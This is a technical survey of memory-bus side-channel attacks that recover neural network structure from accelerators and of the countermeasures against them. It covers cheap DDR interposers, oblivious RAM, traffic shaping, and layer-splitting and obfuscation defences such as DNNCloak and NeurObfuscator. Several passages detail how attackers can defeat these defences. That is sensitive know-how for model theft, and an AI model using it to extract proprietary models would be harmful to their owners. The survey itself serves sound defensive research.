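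Probing the bus has also become much cheaper. In 2025, three research projects used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, needed less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM interposer, which KU Leuven says cost under 50 euros. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer generation of server memory, again for under $1,000. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment.

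The DDR5 interposers of 2025 were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The board costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

These experiments attacked keys and protected programs on server processors. None recovered a neural network from an accelerator, and the TEE.fail researchers also needed control of the operating system. Their equipment could monitor only one memory channel, on servers that need at least 16, so a model thief using it there would probably see only part of the trace. That part might still be useful, since DeepSniffer needs only one shared address to link two layers, but measuring whole arrays would be harder. A small device with fewer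 channels would expose more of its traffic to each probe.

An attacker also needs access to the hardware. KU Leuven mentions data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server. Anyone who buys a phone, a camera or a car has access to the hardware inside it.

Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that trusted execution environments, the protected modes that these experiments attacked, can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute. But the provider has physical access to the servers, and Intel considers interposer attacks outside the scope of its server memory encryption. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

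The experiments strengthen the case for the kind of encryption MGX uses. Intel's server encryption has no version numbers, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and both WireTap and TEE.fail exploited that repetition. DDRop makes the processor read old data that still decrypts correctly. With MGX, the ciphertext would change with every write, and old data would fail the integrity check. MGX would still leave the addresses visible to all of these interposers.

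Memory in the same package as the processor is much harder to probe, and Lee and colleagues note that some threat models for graphics processors treat it as trusted, like the chip itself. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of Nvidia's protected mode for graphics processors, also excludes attackers who open the package to probe the memory inside. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted in this memory because encrypting it would add too much overhead to every access. Instead, the hardware controls which programs can read the weights, and the packaging hides the trace.

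This protection is useful only if the model actually runs on such a chip in its protected mode. Chuang and colleagues used a forged Intel certificate to pass Nvidia's remote check while running programs on an unprotected graphics processor, and they did not have to open the package. Devices with separate memory chips lack even this physical barrier, and a visible trace is a greater risk on them.

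## The case for making the trace independent of the model

If the packaging does not hide the memory trace, a designer who wants to keep the structure secret has to change the trace itself. Disguising only the clues that known attacks use may not be enough, because attackers can switch to others. The 2018 attack needed addresses, while DeepSniffer identified simple chains from times and traffic volumes alone, even when these contained large random errors. On the strictest view, a defence should make the traces of different models indistinguishable, which would defeat every method of analysing them, including those not yet invented.

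### What "oblivious" means

Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026), in *TENNOR*, call a computation oblivious if its memory accesses depend only on public information, such as the length of the input. Oblivious RAM is a protocol that sits between a program and its memory and gives any program this property. Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues (2012), in *Path ORAM*, use the standard definition. Let y be a sequence of requests, each of which reads or writes one block of data, and let A(y) be the accesses that an observer of the memory sees. The protocol is secure if it meets two conditions:

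- for any two sequences y and z of the same length, no feasible computation can tell A(y) from A(z)
- the program gets the right data back, except with negligible probability

The observer therefore can't tell which block the program wanted, when it last used that block, whether two requests were for the same block, or whether a request was a read or a write. This removes the read-after-write links and the address ranges that reveal array sizes. Repeated runs don't help the observer either, because even a million runs form one longer sequence.

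Let T(M, x) be the whole memory trace, including times and amounts, when neural network M processes input x. Hiding the model means T(M₁, x) and T(M₂, x) look the same for any two models in some agreed set. Hiding the input means T(M, x₁) and T(M, x₂) look the same for any two inputs. Oblivious RAM achieves both for addresses, but only between runs that make the same number of requests.

### Path ORAM, step by step

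Path ORAM is the best-known version of the protocol. In an accelerator, it would work as follows.

The off-chip memory holds a binary tree. Each node, called a bucket, has a fixed number of slots, usually four, and each slot holds either a real block or a dummy. An on-chip position map records one leaf for each block. A block is always either on the path from the root to its leaf or in the stash, a small on-chip store for blocks that do not fit in the tree.

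Take a tree with eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7, and a request for a block that the position map assigns to leaf 5.

1. The accelerator looks up leaf 5 and immediately assigns the block to a new random leaf, say 7.
2. It reads every bucket on the path from the root to leaf 5 and puts the real blocks in the stash.
3. It reads or changes the block it wanted.
4. It writes the same path back, from the leaf up to the root. Each bucket receives up to four blocks whose own paths pass through it, and dummies fill the remaining slots. The accelerator encrypts everything afresh, so a block that hasn't changed still looks different.

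The requested block now belongs to leaf 7. The paths to leaves 5 and 7 share only the root and its right child, so the block can go into either of those two buckets. If both are full, it stays in the stash until a later path has room.

The observer learns that the accelerator read and rewrote the path to leaf 5. That leaf was chosen at random, and the accelerator replaces a block's leaf as soon as it uses it, so the next request for the same block will go to a new random leaf, just as a request for any other block would. In a tree with 2ᴸ leaves, every possible series of m paths has the same probability, (1/2ᴸ)ᵐ, whatever the program is doing.

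The protocol fails if the stash overflows. For buckets with five slots, Stefanov and colleagues prove that the chance of needing more than R blocks of stash is at most 14 × 0.6002ᴿ. They have no proof for four slots, but their simulations suggest that 147 blocks would keep the chance of failure below 2⁻¹²⁸. They extrapolated this figure from much more frequent failures because ones this rare would take too long to observe. At 64 bytes a block, this stash would take only about 9 kilobytes.

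### What one request costs

Suppose the memory holds 2²⁴ blocks of 64 bytes, or about a gigabyte. A tree with 2²⁴ leaves has 25 levels, counting the root. With four slots per bucket, the accelerator reads 100 blocks and writes 100 to access one, so it moves 12,800 bytes to use 64.

Designers can reduce the number of reads and writes. In simulations by Stefanov and colleagues, a tree with one level fewer worked just as well, which lowers the number to 96 reads and 96 writes. Keeping the top ten levels of the original tree on the chip would take about 262 kilobytes and leave 60 reads and 60 writes. Larger blocks also help a little, since the same gigabyte in 4-kilobyte blocks needs 19 levels, or 76 reads and 76 writes.

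The position map adds memory accesses because it is too large to keep on the chip. With 2²⁴ entries of 24 bits each, it takes up about 50 megabytes, while an on-chip buffer holds a few hundred kilobytes. The usual solution is to store the map in a second, smaller oblivious RAM, whose own map may go into a third, and so on until the last map fits on the chip. Every request then has to go through the whole series. For 16 gigabytes of protected memory, *Palermo* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 576 memory accesses per request.

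Ring ORAM, a later protocol, normally reads one block from each bucket on the path instead of all of them. In *Constants Count*, Ren, Fletcher and colleagues report that it uses bandwidth 2.3 to 4 times more efficiently than Path ORAM. Ye and colleagues found a smaller benefit. In their results, Ring ORAM made 470 accesses per request and ran only 10% faster, because each step has to wait for the previous one.

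### Where the figure of ten comes from

Papers on neural networks often put the overhead of oblivious RAM at about ten times. Hu and colleagues reject it for graphics processors, saying it needs up to ten times the memory bandwidth, but they give no measurement or source for that number. In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) also give a figure of ten times, but for latency, and they cite another paper for it.

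The tenfold figure most likely comes from research on secure processors. *Flat ORAM* says programs slow down by 2 to 10 times under Path ORAM and credits this range to two papers from 2012 and 2013. Stefanov and colleagues cite slowdowns of 1.2 to 5 times for standard benchmarks and database queries. If so, ten is the top of a range of slowdowns for whole programs, and later authors have repeated it as a figure for memory traffic.

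Oblivious RAM can slow a program far less than it slows each memory access, because an ordinary processor finds most of its data in its caches and uses oblivious RAM only for the rest. If a program spends 3% of its time waiting for memory and each wait becomes 100 times longer, the program takes about four times as long.

An accelerator is less protected from this overhead because it streams large arrays and may use each weight only briefly. The twelfth layer of VGG-16 has 2,359,296 bytes of filters, or 36,864 blocks of 64 bytes. At 200 transfers per block, loading the filters once would move about 472 megabytes. At a memory bandwidth of 10 gigabytes per second, this would take 47 milliseconds, compared with 0.24 milliseconds for the filters alone. The layer's arithmetic takes only 1.8 milliseconds at 256 multiplications per nanosecond, so the layer would run about 26 times slower. This estimate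 leaves out the feature maps and the position map. *Neural ORAM* avoids much of this overhead by shuffling addresses without making the accesses fully oblivious.

### An attack that needs no addresses

Despite this overhead, oblivious RAM hides only which block the accelerator uses. Its security definition compares access sequences of the same length, so the number of requests remains visible, and Stefanov and colleagues explicitly leave out when and how often requests occur. A layer that reads two megabytes of filters still makes far more requests than one that reads two kilobytes.

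*Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* shows how much an attacker can learn from memory bandwidth. The researchers built VTA, an open-source accelerator, on an FPGA and ran six image classifiers on it. They added a counter for the bytes read from memory and sampled it 250,000 times a second. The attacker in this experiment is a malicious hypervisor, the software that divides a cloud server among its customers. The researchers argue that another customer on the same accelerator could get similar information by watching its own bandwidth drop, but they did not test this.

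The attacker uses one program to look for places where the traffic pattern changes, which probably mark the boundaries between layers. A second program compares the traffic between two boundaries with recordings of known layers, because each combination of layer dimensions and tile sizes produces its own pattern of bursts. The attacker makes these recordings beforehand, assuming that the victim uses the fastest tile sizes.

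The table gives the results with the boundary detector set to miss no layer boundaries. Precision is the share of reported boundaries that were real. The last two columns give the share of layers that an attacker identifies correctly when they already know where every layer starts and stops.

| Network | Boundary precision | Layers identified from run time alone | Layers identified from bandwidth |
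|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VGG-11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 0.958 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.896 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.72 | 0.851 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.33 | 0.824 | 0.877 |

Both stages of the attack worked perfectly on the three simple chains. The ResNets resisted the attack better because some of their layers are too short for the detector to separate cleanly, and two out of three boundaries reported for ResNet-50 were false. The high identification rates for the ResNets therefore overstate what the whole attack would recover. The attacker also chooses from a catalogue of recorded layers, which is easier than measuring a layer with unknown dimensions.

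The researchers propose one countermeasure in software and another in hardware. In software, the compiler can give every layer the same tile size, which makes the traffic more even. To estimate the slowdown, they ran each network with 800 different tile configurations. The median configuration took about 1.2 times as long as the fastest, and some took 1.6 to 2 times as long. (The paper's abstract gives only the 1.6 figure.) These figures measure the slowdown from a poor choice of tile size, but the researchers did not run the attack against a network with equal tiles. Even if the bursts were all alike, a layer with more tiles would still take longer.

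The hardware countermeasure, traffic shaping, splits the accelerator's transfers into pieces of equal size and sends them at equal intervals, with fake transfers in the gaps. At a constant 200 megabytes per second, the six networks took 14.6% longer on average and 19.3% longer in the worst case. The boundary detector's precision fell to 0.03 for AlexNet, 0.01 for VGG-11 and about 0.0001 for VGG-16. For the ResNets, the attacker could not pick out the true boundaries even with 10,000 false boundaries for each true one.

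### How traffic shaping works

A shaper can send exactly one request in each time slot. If several requests arrive together, they wait in a queue, and if the queue is empty, the shaper sends a dummy access.

| Slot | Requests from network A | Sent for A | Requests from network B | Sent for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | real | 1 | real |
| 2 | 0 | real | 0 | dummy |
| 3 | 0 | real | 5 | real |
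| 4 | 0 | dummy | 0 | real |
| 5 | 0 | dummy | 0 | real |
| 6 | 2 | real | 0 | real |
| 7 | 0 | real | 0 | real |
| 8 | 0 | dummy | 0 | dummy |

An observer sees eight evenly spaced requests for both networks and can no longer tell from the pattern that network A made five real requests and network B made six. The fixed rate wastes bandwidth and also delays requests, since the last of B's five simultaneous requests waits four slots. A faster rate would shorten the queue but require more dummy accesses.

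Dummy requests must look exactly like real ones. With Path ORAM, a dummy access reads and rewrites a random path, and a real access appears to do the same. Reads and writes must also follow a fixed pattern. According to *Obsidian* (2024), the shaper in SESAME adds so much latency and power that it discourages use in small real-time devices, although a compiler can cut the delay by fitting the tile sizes to the fixed rate.

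An observer can time a perfectly even stream from start to end and multiply the duration by the rate to get an upper limit on the total traffic volume. At 200 megabytes per second, for example, a network that moves 138 megabytes per image needs at least 0.69 seconds, while one that moves 20 megabytes can finish in 0.1 seconds. This limit is only one number for a whole network, but it might be enough to pick out a published model from a short list.

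To close this gap, the accelerator has to keep sending dummy accesses until a time that doesn't depend on the model, and hold back the answer until then. If all models must look alike, every run has to take as long as the slowest model's. Rounding the duration up to one of a few fixed values adds less delay but reveals a little about the model. With three permitted durations, an observer learns at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and repeated runs reveal nothing more as long as each model always gets the same duration.

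### Hiding the model without hiding the input

Path ORAM protects programs whose next address may depend on secret data. In a convolutional network that doesn't skip zeros, the addresses don't depend on the input. In the notation above, T(M, x₁) and T(M, x₂) are already the same, so the designer only has to hide M.

A common padded schedule may be enough to make the trace independent of which model in a set is running. The designer fixes one list of addresses, amounts and times that is large enough for every model in the set. Each model's real transfers go into the list, and dummy accesses fill the rest. If one model has a bypass, the list includes the extra read, which is a dummy access for models without one. The scheme needs no tree, stash or position map.

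A rough calculation with the two VGG-16 layers from the earlier table suggests that a shared schedule adds much less traffic than Path ORAM. Together the layers move 5.9 million bytes if each array crosses the bus once. To look alike, each must appear to move the larger of the two inputs, the larger set of filters and the larger output, which comes to 11.4 million bytes for the pair. That is 1.9 times the original traffic, compared with 200 times in the Path ORAM example above. A real schedule would have to cover many more layers and repeated transfers, and it protects only the models that fit into it. Including one very large network in the set greatly increases the traffic for all the small ones.

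Embedding tables are different because the memory addresses they are read from reveal the input. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers by fetching the row assigned to it in a large table, and a recommendation system does the same for a film or an advertisement. Ye and colleagues point out that an observer who sees these addresses could reconstruct a user's entire prompt, even though all the data is encrypted.

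A fixed schedule would have to read the whole table at every lookup. With 2²⁴ rows, that means nearly 17 million reads, compared with 200 transfers for Path ORAM. But for the filters of a convolutional layer, the accelerator needs every row anyway, so it has no choice of row to hide. Suh, Xiong and colleagues (2025) avoid the lookup with deep hash embedding, which computes the numbers from the input instead of fetching them from a table.

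### Specialised designs

Several designs reduce the cost of obliviousness by using something that the designer knows about the program.

*LAORAM* (Rajat, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) is designed for training embedding tables. The rows that successive examples need look almost random, so earlier methods that group rows by past use gain very little. But during training, the upcoming examples are available in advance. LAORAM uses them to find rows that will be needed at about the same time, and assigns those rows to the same random path. If it groups S rows perfectly, it reads only one path for every S lookups. Such groups are harder to fit back into the tree, so LAORAM uses larger buckets near the root, where many paths meet. Rajat and colleagues report that LAORAM was 5 times faster than Path ORAM on a recommendation dataset and 5.4 times faster on a language dataset.

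These gains may not carry over to other settings. Ye and colleagues simulated grouping with larger buckets on an artificial program that reads its data strictly in order, which should be ideal for grouping. The speedup never exceeded 3.2 times, because larger groups filled the stash and forced the system to make dummy accesses to empty it. A system that answers users' questions also can't look ahead to questions it hasn't received.

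Palermo speeds up oblivious RAM without relying on such knowledge. Ye and colleagues found that Ring ORAM spends 72% of its run time waiting, mainly because it finishes each lookup in the position map before starting the next step, and each request before starting the next request. Palermo works out which of these steps depend on one another and runs the others at the same time, which raised memory use from 21% of the available bandwidth to 59%. Across a mixture of programs that included deep learning, Palermo was 2.2 times faster than Ring ORAM, and 2.8 times faster when it also fetched neighbouring data in advance. The controller takes up 5.78 square millimetres and uses 2.14 watts, which is small for a server processor but might not be for an accelerator in a camera. Overlapping requests also helps only while there is idle bandwidth, and an accelerator that streams weights may have little.

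TENNOR shows the largest gain, but on the narrowest task. Qu and colleagues train networks whose last layer has hundreds of thousands of neurons. To save work, the system uses the weights of only the few neurons that matter most for each training example, but the choice of neurons reveals something about the example. TENNOR hides this choice by going through all the neurons in a fixed order and, for each one, obliviously collecting the training examples that use it. It was between 13 and 470 times faster per batch than the more obvious approach of fetching the chosen neurons through an oblivious RAM, in this case Path ORAM, and cut one run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes.

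However, TENNOR runs on ordinary processors in Intel's protected mode, and its threat model excludes timing attacks. It also treats the positions of the non-zero input values as public, although Qu and colleagues estimate that hiding them would add at most 0.07% to the run time. Their definition also treats fixed parameters as public, so the guarantee protects the training data and the weights, but an observer could still learn the layer's width.

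## The case for hiding only the most revealing accesses

A designer may not need to make whole traces indistinguishable. The 2018 attack used read-after-write links to find where each layer began, then used the sizes of the arrays to calculate the layer's dimensions. Without reliable boundaries, the attacker can't tell which bytes belong to which layer, and so has no reliable sizes to put into the equations. Some researchers therefore add memory accesses only to hide the few clues that known attacks need, and leave the rest of the trace visible. This should add much less overhead than oblivious RAM, but an attacker who finds another clue can get around it.

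### Shuffling memory around each boundary

*Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, 2019), also circulated as *Neural ORAM*, describes an early defence of this kind. The accelerator shuffles a small block of memory just before each layer boundary, so that the accesses around the boundary go to unpredictable addresses.

The shuffle itself must not reveal the new order. In the simplest version, the accelerator reads every address in the block in turn and keeps the values on the chip. It then writes to the same addresses in turn, giving each a freshly encrypted value from a random place in the block. An observer sees the same sequence of reads and writes whatever the new order is. Liu and colleagues instead use the Melbourne shuffle, which needs on-chip space for only about √N values to shuffle N of them.

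If the block has 512 addresses, the accelerator shuffles it at a random moment in the 512 clock cycles before the new layer starts, and for the next 512 cycles the network works inside the shuffled block. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker recognises the shuffle and so knows this window, but not where in it the layer boundary falls. With a window at each end of a layer, the attacker has about 512², or 262,000, combinations of start and end to test.

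The design also renames every memory address once, at compile time, so that arrays no longer occupy unbroken stretches. *CloakLM* applies a related idea to the order in which a graphics processor loads a model's layers. Renaming alone can't hide the boundaries between layers, and Liu and colleagues accept that it doesn't stop the attack. Suppose a layer writes its output to addresses 100, 101 and 102, which the renaming turns into 7, 52 and 31. The next layer has to read those same three renamed addresses to get the data, so the attacker still sees it reading what the previous layer wrote. Any one-to-one renaming preserves these read-after-write links. It also preserves the number of different addresses, so the attacker can count them instead of measuring a range.

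Finally, the accelerator adds dummy accesses inside each window until every address in the block has had one read and one write. The attacker's exact counts then become upper limits. But a dummy write is convincing only if a read follows it, because a network has no reason to store values it never uses. In an example from *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi add 784 dummy writes to 1,568 real ones in the first layer of a scaled-down VGG-16. The attacker waits for the next layer and discards every write whose value that layer doesn't read.

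Liu and colleagues tested the full defence on four small simulated networks with four to eight layers. Without protection, the attack left one to eight possible structures for each network. With all three techniques, each doubling of the window multiplied the number of possible structures by a roughly constant factor, and the scale on the deepest network's chart reaches 10²⁰. Memory accesses rose by 4.5% on average with 64-address blocks and by 39% with 512-address blocks.

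These counts probably overstate the protection. Liu and colleagues assume that after the renaming, an attacker can't count feature map accesses and filter accesses separately. But outside the windows, the attacker can still tell them apart, because the accelerator never writes to filter addresses.

The blocks stay the same size as layers grow, so the relative overhead shrinks, but so does the attacker's relative uncertainty. VGG-16's first layer writes 3,211,264 values, and an uncertainty of 512 values at each end changes that total by only 0.03%. An attacker who guesses that the layer has 64 filters still finds a width of 224, since a width of 223 would mean 28,608 fewer values. Many of the extra candidates probably have roughly the right sizes, and dimensions that no designer would choose.

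### The four clues that DNNCloak hides

Che and Wang (2022), in *DNNCloak*, work from a longer list of clues and give each one its own countermeasure.

| Clue | What an attacker learns from it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Read-after-write links | where each layer begins | split each layer into a chain of sublayers |
| Number of addresses a layer uses | the layer's dimensions | keep a random part of each output on the chip |
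| Access intensity (accesses per millisecond) | where the type of layer changes | add dummy accesses to pooling layers |
| Filter addresses | where each layer begins, because its filters sit in a new region | remap all addresses |

Since shuffling can't remove the real links between layers, DNNCloak adds false ones. For example, the twelfth layer of VGG-16 reads a feature map of 100,352 bytes and writes another of the same size. If DNNCloak split this layer in two, the first sublayer would read the top half of the input, plus a little overlap, and write the top half of the output. The second would read the bottom half of the input and the output just written, ignore that output, and write the bottom half. The two halves together make up the normal output, so the network's answer doesn't change, but the attacker sees a read-after-write link in the middle of the layer and counts two layers.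 DNNCloak chooses the number of sublayers at random for each layer, and the average is called the divide rate.

The accelerator disguises the size of each output by keeping part of it in a special buffer and sending the rest to memory. If the output has S bytes, the buffer can hold B bytes and T is a random fraction, the attacker sees S − B·T bytes. T has to vary because an attacker could add back a constant amount.

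A 32-kilobyte buffer can hide only 1% of the 3.2 million bytes that VGG-16's first layer writes. Che and Wang expect splitting the layer to help. At a divide rate of 32, each sublayer would write about 100,000 bytes, and the buffer could hold a third of them. But the next real layer needs the output of all 32 sublayers, so the hidden parts of all of them would have to fit in the same 32 kilobytes. An attacker who adds up the writes for the whole layer will therefore be wrong by at most 1%, unless the accelerator later writes some of the hidden data to memory, where the attacker would see it.

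Hiding access intensity is simpler. In Che and Wang's tests, convolutional layers made about 95 memory accesses per millisecond and pooling layers about 32. The accelerator therefore adds roughly two dummy accesses for each real one during pooling. Pooling takes up little of the run time, so the effect on the whole network is usually small.

DNNCloak remaps addresses with a Feistel network, a standard construction in cryptography that makes a reversible scrambler out of almost any function. (Liu and colleagues use one for their renaming too.) The hardware splits an address into a left half L and a right half R. In each round it computes:

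new L = R

new R = L ⊕ F(R, key)

F can be any function that mixes R with a secret key. Take the four-bit address 0110 (6 in decimal), where L is 01 and R is 10, and suppose F(10, key) is 11. The new L is the old R, 10. The new R is 01 ⊕ 11, which is also 10, so the address becomes 1010 (10 in decimal). To reverse the round, the hardware takes the old R from the new L, computes F again and XORs the result with the new R to recover the old L, 01.

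The hardware can reverse every round of the remapping, so two addresses never end up in the same place. Practical versions repeat the round with different keys. The remapping needs only 6 bytes of on-chip storage and takes less than three clock cycles. A table listing a random new place for every address would be far too big for the chip.

The remapping scatters each layer's filters across memory, so the attacker no longer sees the accesses jump to a new region when a layer begins. But it still maps each address to a single new one, so a write to address 6 and a later read of address 6 both appear at address 10.

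DNNCloak also uses a weight format that reduces the delay caused by encryption. It shuffles the nine weights in each 3×3 slice of a filter, leaves out the ones close to zero and encrypts only a short header that records the original positions. The accelerator then encrypts about 10% of the weight data, and in simulations the smaller volume of weights more than made up for the extra accesses. When Che and Wang retrained a partly exposed VGG-16 with a tenth of the original training images, the format protected it as well as full encryption did. But the remaining weights are stored unencrypted, and shuffling doesn't change their sum. An attacker can add them up to learn how each slice responds to an input patch in which all the values are equal.

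### What the AlexNet results measure

Che and Wang report how well the defence protects AlexNet at several divide rates.

| Divide rate | Possible structures | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| no splitting | 24 | 57.30% |
| 8 | 5.53 × 10⁸ | 43.56% |
| 16 | 8.94 × 10¹⁰ | 11.56% |
| 32 | 1.28 × 10¹³ | 0.91% |

The 24 in the top row counts sets of dimensions, as in the 2018 attack. The other three numbers appear to count something else, namely the ways to group the sublayers back into AlexNet's eight layers. At a divide rate of 32, an attacker sees 8 × 32 = 256 sublayers with 255 gaps between them, and has to pick the seven gaps that are real boundaries. The number of ways to do that is:

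C(255, 7) = 255! / (7! × 248!) ≈ 1.28 × 10¹³

The same calculation reproduces the figures for divide rates of 8 and 16. The full search space could be even larger, because the calculation assumes that the attacker knows the network has eight layers, and because each grouping would leave several possible sets of dimensions. But the calculation treats every gap as equally likely to be a real boundary. If any clue distinguishes the real boundaries, the attacker needs to consider only one grouping.

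For the accuracy column, Che and Wang trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, treating the extra sublayers as layers. Random guessing would get about 1% right, so at a divide rate of 32 the copy had learned nothing. They attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. But an overfitted network normally does better than chance. It seems more likely that a plain chain of about 256 layers was too deep to train with AlexNet's settings.

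Whatever its cause, the fall in accuracy rules out only copying the decoy literally. The usual threat model assumes that the attacker knows the accelerator's design. Such an attacker would know that it splits layers and would have no reason to train a chain of 256 layers. They could try to merge the sublayers, or use the total size of the filters to look for a published network that fits. Splitting leaves that total unchanged, although the weight format makes it less exact by leaving out small weights. Even an attacker who ignored the trace and trained an ordinary AlexNet would reach 57.30% accuracy.

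A better test would give the attacker both the trace and the design of the defence, then compare the best copy they could train with the best they could train without the trace. Che and Wang don't report such a test.

Shrivastava and Sarangi built their own version of DNNCloak to compare with NeuroPlug, and measured the leak more directly. The correlation between the traffic volume an attacker observes and the quantity the defence should hide was 0.923, against 0.211 for random data. By that measure, the disguised traffic still follows the real amounts closely. Fisher information, which indicates how precisely an observer could estimate a hidden value, suggests the opposite, with DNNCloak scoring 0.038 and random data 0.123. Shrivastava and Sarangi take DNNCloak's low score as evidence that it works against attacks based on addresses, but the evidence is weak because random data, which should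 reveal nothing, scored about three times as high.

### Telling false links from real ones

*NeuroPlug* also describes a way to find the false boundaries. As Shrivastava and Sarangi understand DNNCloak, the second sublayer reads the first one's output and then writes both outputs, including the values it hasn't changed. If the accelerator always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way, the attacker sees some addresses receive the same data they already held. Real layers almost never rewrite unchanged data, so the attacker can identify those boundaries as false without knowing any of the values.

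Fresh encryption of every write would answer this objection. Counter mode uses a new pad for each write, so an observer cannot tell an unchanged value from a changed one. Che and Wang specify counter mode and say that the accelerator never reuses a pad, so the objection applies only if a designer substitutes a weaker scheme. *SparseLock*, an earlier defence by Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023), describes version numbers that increase whenever a tile leaves the chip, but it uses them to detect tampering.

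The extra version numbers need not add much overhead. MGX already derives version numbers on the chip from the input count and the layer number, and a designer could replace the layer number with a sublayer number. AlexNet at a divide rate of 32 would have about 256 sublayers, which would just fit in MGX's 8-bit layer field. VGG-16, with 16 layers including the fully connected ones, would need one more bit.

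The objection may also rest on a misreading. Che and Wang say that the sublayers' outputs add up to the layer's output, which suggests that each sublayer writes only its own share and rewrites nothing.

But fresh encryption hides only values, and an attacker could still recognise the false links from the pattern of reads. The next real layer needs the output of every sublayer, so it has to read data that a later sublayer has already read as a decoy. In a simple chain like VGG-16, only one layer normally reads each feature map. With DNNCloak, most sublayer outputs would have two readers, some distance apart. An attacker might take the second read for a bypass, but dozens of apparent bypasses from one group of sublayers to the next would point to the real boundary between the groups.

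Filter reads may be an even better guide to layer boundaries. In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi list the regular pattern of these reads as a clue. DNNCloak keeps a layer's filters on the chip while it works through the sublayers, so new filters arrive only when a real layer begins. The attacker can still recognise the filters after the remapping because their addresses remain read-only.

Some filters, such as the 2.4 million bytes in VGG-16's twelfth layer, are too large to keep on the chip. The accelerator has to read them again from the same addresses for each sublayer, and the repetition shows which sublayers belong together. Whether or not the filters fit on the chip, an attacker might find AlexNet's seven real boundaries without testing trillions of groupings. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to make every sublayer appear to load its own filters, which would take many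 more dummy reads than the design includes.

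## The case for rewriting the network before it runs

DNNCloak needs a special buffer and address-remapping circuits, which can't be added to a chip that is already in a phone or a server. But software alone could split a layer into sublayers. Some researchers therefore leave the hardware unchanged and use a tool that, before deployment, turns the network into a different one that gives the same answers. The device runs this decoy like any other network, and even an attacker who reads the trace without error recovers the decoy's structure.

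Rewriting the network before it runs can protect existing devices, and the owner does it only once per model. But the rewritten network is a decoy that still contains the original, so its protection depends on how hard the original is to find.

### Changes that leave the answer intact

Li, He and colleagues (2021) present *NeurObfuscator* as the first tool to protect a network's structure purely in software. It can make eight kinds of change.

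| Change | What the tool does | What it mainly disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | splits a layer into two or four smaller ones | sequence of layers |
| Deepening | inserts a layer that copies its input | sequence of layers |
| Skipping | adds the output of an all-zero layer to a feature map | sequence of layers |
| Selective fusion | stops the compiler merging small operations, such as ReLU, into the layer before them | sequence of layers |
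| Widening | duplicates some output channels and adjusts the next layer to match | dimensions |
| Larger filters | surrounds each filter with zeros | dimensions |
| Dummy addition | adds zeros to a layer's output | dimensions |
| Schedule changes | alters the tile sizes that the compiler chose | dimensions |

Deepening shows how a change can leave the answer intact. The inserted layer has as many filters as its input has channels. Each filter is 1×1, and the layer has stride 1, no padding and no bias. Filter k has a weight of 1 for channel k and 0 for every other channel, so the usual formula for a convolution reduces to:

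O[k][y][x] = Σc I[c][y][x] × F[k][c] = I[k][y][x]

Every term in the sum is zero except the one where c equals k, so the output is an exact copy of the input. The inserted layer normally has its own ReLU, which changes nothing because the values have already been through one and are not negative.

Enlarging a filter can preserve the layer's output for a similar reason. Suppose the tool puts a border of zeros around a 3×3 filter to make it 5×5, and adds one more ring of padding to the input. The 16 new weights add nothing to the sum, and the nine original weights still multiply the same nine input values. With stride 1 and an input of width W, the output width stays the same, since W − 5 + 4 + 1 equals W − 3 + 2 + 1.

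If the tool padded the 3×3 filters in the first layer of VGG-16 with zeros to make them 5×5, the accelerator would read 4,800 bytes of filters instead of 1,728. The equations from the 2018 attack would then have one plausible solution, 64 filters of 5×5, so the attacker would recover the layer that ran instead of the one the owner designed. Encryption hides that most of each new filter is zeros. On an accelerator that skips or compresses zeros, however, the extra weights would add little traffic and do much less to hide the original layer.

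### Searching for the most confusing decoy

Every change slows the network. When Li and colleagues applied the changes to single convolutional layers, splitting a layer into four added 38% to 49% to its running time, and preventing fusion added about 15%. Inserting a copying layer added 39% to 89%, and inserting an all-zero layer added 70% to 130%. In a network of 18 layers that take equal time, one four-way split could lengthen the whole run by 2.7%. To limit the slowdown, the tool chooses its changes with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best attempts.

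1. The tool builds its own attacker. It records traces from 6,000 random networks on the device and uses them to train several versions of DeepSniffer's sequence model.
2. It generates 16 random combinations of changes, runs each rewritten network and lets the attacker models predict the layers.
3. It scores each combination by the attacker's layer error rate and the running time.
4. It mixes the better half of the combinations, adds random alterations and discards the worst candidates. The scores usually settle after about 20 rounds.

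The owner sets a latency budget B, such as 0.02 for 2%. If T is the running time of the rewritten network and T* that of the original, the score is:

score = average layer error rate / [ε + ((T − (1 + B)·T*) / T*)²]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The denominator is smallest when the running time equals the budget, so the tool tends to use all the time the owner allows.

With a budget of 2%, the attacker models reached a layer error rate of 2.44 on ResNet-18, or 44 mistakes on an 18-layer network. Li and colleagues tested the other half of the tool on a VGG-19 layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels. After changes that added 2% to the layer's running time, their predictor estimated 207 input channels and 93 output channels.

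An error rate of 2.44 makes the defense look stronger than it is. An attacker who predicted no layers would get a rate of exactly 1, because correcting an empty answer takes one insertion for each real layer. Rates above 1 mostly mean that the attacker has seen many extra layers, which may be easy to remove.

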